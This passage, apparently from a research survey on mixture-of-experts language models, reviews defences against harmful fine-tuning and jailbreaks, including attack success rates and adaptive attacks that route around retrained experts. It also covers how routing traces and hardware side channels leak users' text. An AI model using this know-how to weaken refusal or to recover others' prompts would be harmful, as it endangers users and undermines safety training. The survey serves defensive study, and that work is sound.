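Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without anyone blocking an expert. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied the risk that customers who are allowed to fine-tune a company's model on their own data could slip in harmful examples. In three models, the routing of harmful requests moved further from the original as training went on, and the models gave more harmful answers. The same happened with harmless data, though to a lesser degree.

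Their defence, SafeMoE, penalises this drift with the KL divergence. If the original router gives expert i a probability of $p_i$ and the fine-tuned router gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two routers agree exactly. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is then

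$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25$$

The penalty weights each term by the original probability, so it is largest when fine-tuning lowers the probability of experts to which the original router gave high probability.

Before fine-tuning, SafeMoE records the original router's scores at the last token of 100 harmful requests. It then alternates between ordinary training on the customer's data and short phases that reduce the divergence between the router's current scores and the recorded ones, averaged over the layers. This added about 2 per cent to OLMoE's training time.

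The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and a measure of ability. For the first four models or tasks, the training data contained one harmful example for every ten ordinary ones. The other four models were trained only on 500 harmful examples.

| Model and task | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, SafeMoE | Ability, fine-tuned | Ability, SafeMoE |
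|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU | 2 | 84 | 7 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MMLU | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout, MMLU | 7 | 79 | 3 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
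| Mixtral 8x22B, MMLU | 7 | 78 | 8 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

SafeMoE did better than four defences designed for dense models, the best of which left 13 per cent of answers unsafe in the first row. But it did not always preserve ability. The protected version of gpt-oss-20b scored about six points lower on MMLU than the original, which scored 85.4.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples but did not test an attacker who knew about the penalty and designed the training data around it. The defence also works only if the company controls the training, because anyone who has an open model's weights can fine-tune it without the penalty.

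### Retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

SafeMoE preserves the original model's safety, including its weaknesses. Liang, Wang and colleagues try to improve that safety in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). They argue that ordinary safety training can teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, instead of changing the experts that would have answered. An attacker who finds another route to the unchanged experts could still succeed.

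The RASA method uses pairs of requests with the same harmful aim. In each pair, the model refuses the plain request and answers the jailbreak. RASA selects the experts that run more often on the jailbreaks than on the plain requests and trains only those experts to refuse, keeping the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router, using a KL penalty to make average routing on the jailbreaks resemble routing on the plain requests. It runs both phases in each of three rounds.

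The RASA paper and *SAFEx* use the term "safety-critical" for nearly opposite groups of experts. In *SAFEx*, it refers to experts that control refusal and are often active when the model refuses, while in RASA it refers to experts that are often active when refusal fails.

After training on three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE gave safe answers to 98 to 100 per cent of new requests disguised in the same ways, up from between 10 and 47 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from between 4 and 9 per cent to 100 per cent. Training on one kind protected much less against the others. A Qwen model trained only on persuasive rewording gave safe answers to no more than 6 per cent of requests disguised in the other two ways.

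Scores on MMLU and mathematics stayed about the same or rose. The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 17 to 24 per cent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 per cent in Qwen. Retraining all of Qwen's parameters raised it much further, to between 50 and 97 per cent.

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the weights, knew about RASA and searched for text that would avoid the retrained experts. The attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the original OLMoE, 60 per cent after ordinary safety training and 12 per cent after RASA. This was a single attack on their smallest model. Attacks that adapted over several turns were harder to stop, and even a version of RASA extended to whole conversations gave safe answers only 45 to 55 per cent of the time.

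The paper says RASA retrains 10 to 15 per cent of the experts in each layer. But it also reports that over a whole training run on OLMoE, RASA selected between 234 and 265 experts, and 86 to 96 per cent of them were in the first four layers. RASA must therefore have retrained at least 200 of the 256 experts in those layers at some point, which looks more like retraining the early layers than repairing a few special experts.

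### Spreading refusal out

Another approach, used in *MESA* (ICML 2026), is to make refusal depend on more experts by spreading safety training over them, while changing their established usage as little as possible. On a DeepSeek model, an attack that exploits routing never succeeded against MESA. The same attack succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning with GRPO, and 15.4 per cent of the time against a defence from the conference version of *SAFEx*, which retrains the experts that SAFEx identifies. An attacker who knew how MESA worked might succeed more often.

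In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) put the safety training in the shared experts instead, because these run on every token whatever the router selects. Shared experts were not especially important to safety before this training. In the four models tested, neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests were only 63 to 89 per cent as common in shared experts as in routed ones.

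SEAL trains LoRA adapters on the shared experts and freezes the rest of the model. It trains them on about 41,000 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. Training makes the safe answer more probable relative to the unsafe one. The adapters contain at most 0.25 per cent as many parameters as the model.

The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with before and after SEAL. Ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

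| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After malicious fine-tuning | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

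SEAL only slightly reduced the model's abilities and worked well on plain harmful requests, but many jailbreaks still succeeded. It was weakest against malicious fine-tuning, even though the attacker used only 300 harmful examples. This is to be expected, because an expert that runs on every token is also trained on every token of the attacker's data. A variant that discourages changes to existing safety-related neurons did better in some tests and worse in others.

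These figures cannot be compared directly with those from *SAFEx*, in which DeepSeek-MoE-16B refused 85.2 per cent of harmful requests. In these tests it complied with 61.3 per cent, so the choice of requests and the method of judging answers evidently affect the results a great deal.

Meng and colleagues report that combining SEAL with a defence that acts on the router lowered attack success to 4.8 per cent, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. SEAL can't protect Mixtral, gpt-oss or Qwen3-30B-A3B, because they have no shared experts.

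### Whether refusal lies in the routing or in the experts

These defences reflect different ideas of how a sparse model refuses. The router might detect harmful requests and send them to experts that specialise in refusing. Alternatively, it might send each request to the experts for its topic, which have learned to refuse. Blocking experts could reduce refusal in either case, so the *SAFEx* results do not show which idea is correct.

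Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing depended much more on a request's topic than on whether the request was harmful or whether the model refused it. This suggests that refusal depends mainly on what the experts compute. A small change in routing could still matter if it removed an expert with a large effect on the answer.

To test the role of routing more directly, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts processed each jailbreak prompt in the original OLMoE, then forced the retrained models to use the same experts. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

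| Kind of jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Same, with original routes | RASA | Same, with original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling or word order | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Fictional story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the original routes removed between 51 and 73 per cent of the gain from ordinary safety training. The rest of that gain must have come from changes in the experts or attention. With RASA, almost all of the gain remained. The comparison favours RASA somewhat, because RASA trained its experts with the router frozen, while ordinary training adapted the experts to new routes. Forcing an ordinarily trained model back onto the old routes might also damage abilities other than refusal.

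In another test, Liang and colleagues copied only the retrained experts into the original model. The share of safe answers rose from 10 to 74 per cent, although the router was unchanged. Refusal can therefore be stored largely in the experts, at least when training puts it there.

They also restored the retrained experts' original weights in the RASA model, which lowered the share of safe answers from 100 to 31 per cent. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92 per cent. *SAFEx* lacked this kind of control, but the control is weak here. RASA had left most experts unchanged, so restoring a random group would mostly have replaced weights with identical ones.

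SafeMoE's success is also ambiguous, though it seems to favour the routing explanation. In most of the experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only adapters in the attention modules. The router's and experts' weights stayed fixed, so routing drifted only because the hidden states changed. SafeMoE's penalty on routing drift also keeps the hidden states closer to the original ones, which might preserve refusal whichever experts ran. However, SafeMoE had a similar effect when they trained all of OLMoE's parameters, reducing unsafe answers from 58 to 2 per cent.

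The two papers also differ on where in OLMoE the important routing happens. SafeMoE found the most drift in the upper layers, and protecting only the upper half of the model worked about as well as protecting all of it. RASA selected its experts almost entirely from the first four layers. However, RASA compares two wordings of a request while SafeMoE compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and early layers may simply be more sensitive to wording.

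*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that usage alone can identify the experts behind refusal. Some experts seemed important for safety because of how often the router ranked them first, but they did not predict which changes to the model's internal vectors would affect refusal. The paper suggests that ranking frequency may identify experts that detect harm rather than those that produce the refusal. It also leaves open how much the attention layers contribute to refusal, which none of the tests on experts can show.

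## What routing choices reveal about the text

The router selects experts based on a token's hidden state, so anyone who can see which experts ran learns something about the text. Yona and colleagues recovered prompts by filling an expert to capacity and watching the effect on the output. An observer with a routing trace, a record of the experts selected for each token, can learn about the text without interfering with the model.

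### How much a set of experts can encode

A router that selects K of N experts can produce

$$\binom{N}{K} = \frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}$$

different sets. If it used them all equally often, each selection would carry the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A layer that selects 8 of 64 experts, as in OLMoE, has about 4.4 billion possible sets, or 32 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes under 16 bits, so a single layer could in principle give every token its own set of experts.

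| Model | Experts selected | Possible sets per layer | Bits per layer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion | 40.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 7 × 10³³ | 112 |

One layer of Mixtral can't identify a token, but its 32 layers together have room for up to 154 bits.

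Real traces carry less, partly because routers use some experts much more than others. If two of OLMoE's eight selected experts were the same on every token, the router would only be choosing 6 of the other 62, and the limit would fall to 25.9 bits. Layers also repeat each other. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets selected in two layers, their joint entropy is

$$H(I_1, I_2) = H(I_1) + H(I_2) - I(I_1; I_2)$$

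The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much one selection reveals about the other. If the first layer's selection always determined the second's, the second would add no information.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, estimated the entropy of expert selections in gpt-oss-20b. The theoretical limit across its 24 layers is 363 bits per token, but the measured layer entropies added up to 206 bits. This is an average of about 8.6 bits per layer, equivalent to choosing among about 380 equally common sets of experts, out of 35,960 possible sets. The true total is below 206 bits because the first seven layers share a lot of information.

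Some of the remaining information is about the context, since the same word can go to different experts in different texts. The bound therefore shows only that a trace could hold enough information to identify a token, which takes 17.6 bits in gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088. It also suggests that balancing the load across experts can make routing reveal more about the tokens, because entropy is highest when all sets of experts are equally common.

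The hash routing in DeepSeek-V4's first three layers is a special case because it ignores the context. Anyone who knew the hash could identify a token from its experts, unless several tokens shared the same set.

### Recovering text from expert selections

To find out how much text an observer could recover, Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in pieces of 32 tokens. They recorded the four experts selected in every layer and trained decoders to turn these records back into text. They tested the decoders on 10 million other tokens from the same collection.

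A small network given each token's routing trace separately recovered 63.1 per cent of tokens. A transformer given the traces of all 32 tokens together recovered 91.2 per cent, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8 per cent of the time. Neighbouring traces can help identify the correct token when its own trace fits two candidates about equally well.

At 91.2 per cent accuracy, about three tokens in a 32-token passage are wrong. If errors were independent, only about 5 per cent of passages would have no errors. An observer would usually learn what a text is about but couldn't rely on any particular name or number in it. OpenWebText contains some passwords and access keys, and the decoder probably does worse on these than on average, because context doesn't help much in guessing a random string.

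The observer needs the expert selections for every token, the model's tokenizer, and examples of text with matching traces to train the decoder. Anyone can produce such examples for an open-weight model by running a copy. The observer doesn't need the router's scores or the hidden states. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test a decoder on a different model from the one it was trained on, or systematically study how accuracy changes in longer texts.

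They did test noise, by replacing a random share of the selections with random experts. This lowered accuracy, but they could still recover some of the text. A trace of gpt-oss-20b contains 96 selections per token, so corrupting a tenth of them leaves about 86 intact. Rounding differences between an attacker's copy and the operator's server should matter even less. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of two engines, 10 per cent of routers differed. If each of those routers swapped one of its eight experts, just over 1 per cent of selections would change.

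It is still unknown how accuracy depends on the number of layers the observer can see, because testing this would have required Nuriyev and Kulp to retrain their decoder for each case. The closest evidence comes from dense models that save time by skipping inactive neurons. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) observed only whether each of 100 neurons in the first layer was active, and recovered prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in which 1 is a perfect match. Those signals can carry up to 100 bits, far more than the routing choices in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that an observer may not need every layer.

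### Watching experts through shared hardware

An outsider normally can't see which experts a model selects, but running an expert takes time and uses memory, and other programs on the same machine may be able to detect this activity. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) built four ways to detect it, two for CPUs and two for GPUs.

An attacker can detect more about each token while the model is writing than while it is reading a prompt. When the model reads a prompt, the software groups the tokens by expert, so an attacker can see how many tokens each expert received but not which ones. When the model writes, it processes one token at a time, so an attacker can see which set of experts handled each token. Ding and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct answers word for word, but tried only to infer particular facts from prompts.

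The table shows how often they correctly identified which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health prompt mentioned. Random guessing would succeed 0.9 per cent of the time. The table's figures come from exact records of the load on each expert, not from hardware measurements.

| Model | Experts per layer | Free wording, short | Free wording, long | Known form, short | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
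| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 56.5% | 68.8% | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 96.8% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 47.3% | 16.6% |

The attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with real hardware measurements on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only for short prompts in a format the attacker knew. TinyMixtral leaked much less, as expected of a model with four large experts per layer.

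Ding and colleagues recovered 93.6 per cent of the tokens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers from exact routing records, 92.8 per cent from measurements on a CPU and 82.5 per cent from measurements on a GPU. Their decoder was simpler than Nuriyev and Kulp's, but their task was also easier because the answers came from three known collections, each with between about 18,000 and 40,000 distinct tokens. A decoder trained only on medical answers recovered 67.8 per cent of tokens in a general collection, and training on all three collections raised this to 92.6 per cent.

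The attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model and share its software library. The CPU attacks also require it to run on the same processor core, and one of the GPU attacks requires permission to read the chip's performance counters. With three other programs running the same model, the share of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2 to 81.4 per cent on the CPU and from 94.3 to 68.3 per cent on the GPU. Text recovery would probably be much worse at that accuracy, since an error rate of under 6 per cent on the GPU had already lowered it by 11 points.

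*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal, the timing of a matrix-multiplication unit built into some Intel server processors. The unit powers down in stages when idle and is slow to restart, so a program on the same core can time its own use of the unit to tell how recently another program used it.

They tested this on a small model they built with two experts, one of which ran on each input. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The attack always identified the right expert when the difference was at least eight layers, but its accuracy fell to 69 per cent at three layers and to 46 per cent, no better than guessing, at two. They say this design mirrors an asymmetry in Mixtral, but Mixtral's experts all have the same dimensions, as do those in most released models. Experts of the same size take about the same time to process a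 token, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would work on such models.

### Who could see a routing trace

*MoEcho* and *GATEBLEED* assume an attacker who rents part of the cloud machine that runs the model. Both experiments used a single machine, whereas large services spread each layer over many processors and mix the tokens of many users in every step. An attacker on such a service would probably see only the combined load of many requests on some of the experts. Traffic between processors might reveal more, but Ding and colleagues leave that for future work.

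The owner of the hardware is in a stronger position. Some customers use confidential virtual machines, which encrypt memory so that the owner cannot read it. Jo and colleagues ran their attack from the host computer on a model inside one. The encryption hid the contents of memory but not which parts the model was reading. They did not test a mixture-of-experts model, but the parts of memory that such a model reads also depend on the input.

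Partners in distributed inference each run part of a model on their own machines. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) warns that attackers could combine partial observations from several points in such a system. But a partner that runs an expert already receives the hidden states of the tokens routed to it, which contain more information than the routing does. Routing traces are more useful to someone who can see where the data goes but not the data itself.

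Logs may be the easiest source of routing data, because operators record routing to monitor load, find faults and audit safety. The operator usually has the text already, so the danger is that it deletes the text but keeps the log, or shares the log more widely than the text.

Such logs can also expose the data used to fine-tune a model. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that predicts whether a given text was in that data. The attacker could see the probabilities of output tokens and had fine-tuned similar models for practice. Adding each expert's average routing probability over the text raised the share of training texts detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points in nine tests, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. For OLMoE on scientific papers, the share rose from 86.9 to 95.3 per cent. The attack was already effective without the routing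 data, but the gain shows that averaging over a whole text does not make a log harmless. A list of the selected experts, without their probabilities, worked about as well as the averages.

### What protection costs

Isolation is the most direct defence against neighbours. An operator can give each customer separate processor cores and GPUs, though this leaves some of them idle, and can block access to performance counters. To counter the *GATEBLEED* signal, Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that the operating system reset the matrix unit whenever it switches between programs. At fewer than ten switches per second, the resets raised power use and reduced speed by less than 2 per cent, but at about 1,000 switches per second they raised power use by 11.6 per cent and slowed the work by 30 per cent. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants.

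Constant-time execution makes the hardware do the same work whatever the input. A mixture-of-experts layer would have to run every expert and discard the outputs the router did not select, which multiplies the work of the routed experts by N/K. The increase is eightfold for a layer that selects 2 of 16 experts and 56-fold for Kimi K3, so the model loses the main advantage of its design. Keeping only the matrix unit in a constant state adds much less overhead. Leaving it always on used up to 12 per cent more power, and always treating it as powered down made the work 35 per cent slower.

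An operator can add noise to the routing itself or only to the logs. Random routing may make answers worse, and Nuriyev and Kulp leave measuring how much to future work. Noise in the logs does not affect answers but makes the logs less accurate. When Tan and colleagues added enough noise to the logs to reduce the gain from routing data in the OLMoE test from 8.4 to 1.6 points, the correlation between the noisy and true expert loads fell to 0.59. An operator who only wants to balance load may lose less accuracy than this suggests, because independent noise largely cancels out in totals over many requests.

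Nuriyev and Kulp mainly recommend protecting expert selections as carefully as the text itself. An operator would apply the same access rules and deletion dates to both, which takes little computing time but makes the logs less convenient for engineers. Many uses don't require a trace for each token, and an operator who keeps only load totals over many users also saves storage. A full record for gpt-oss-20b takes about 60 bytes per token, compared with 3 for the token ID.
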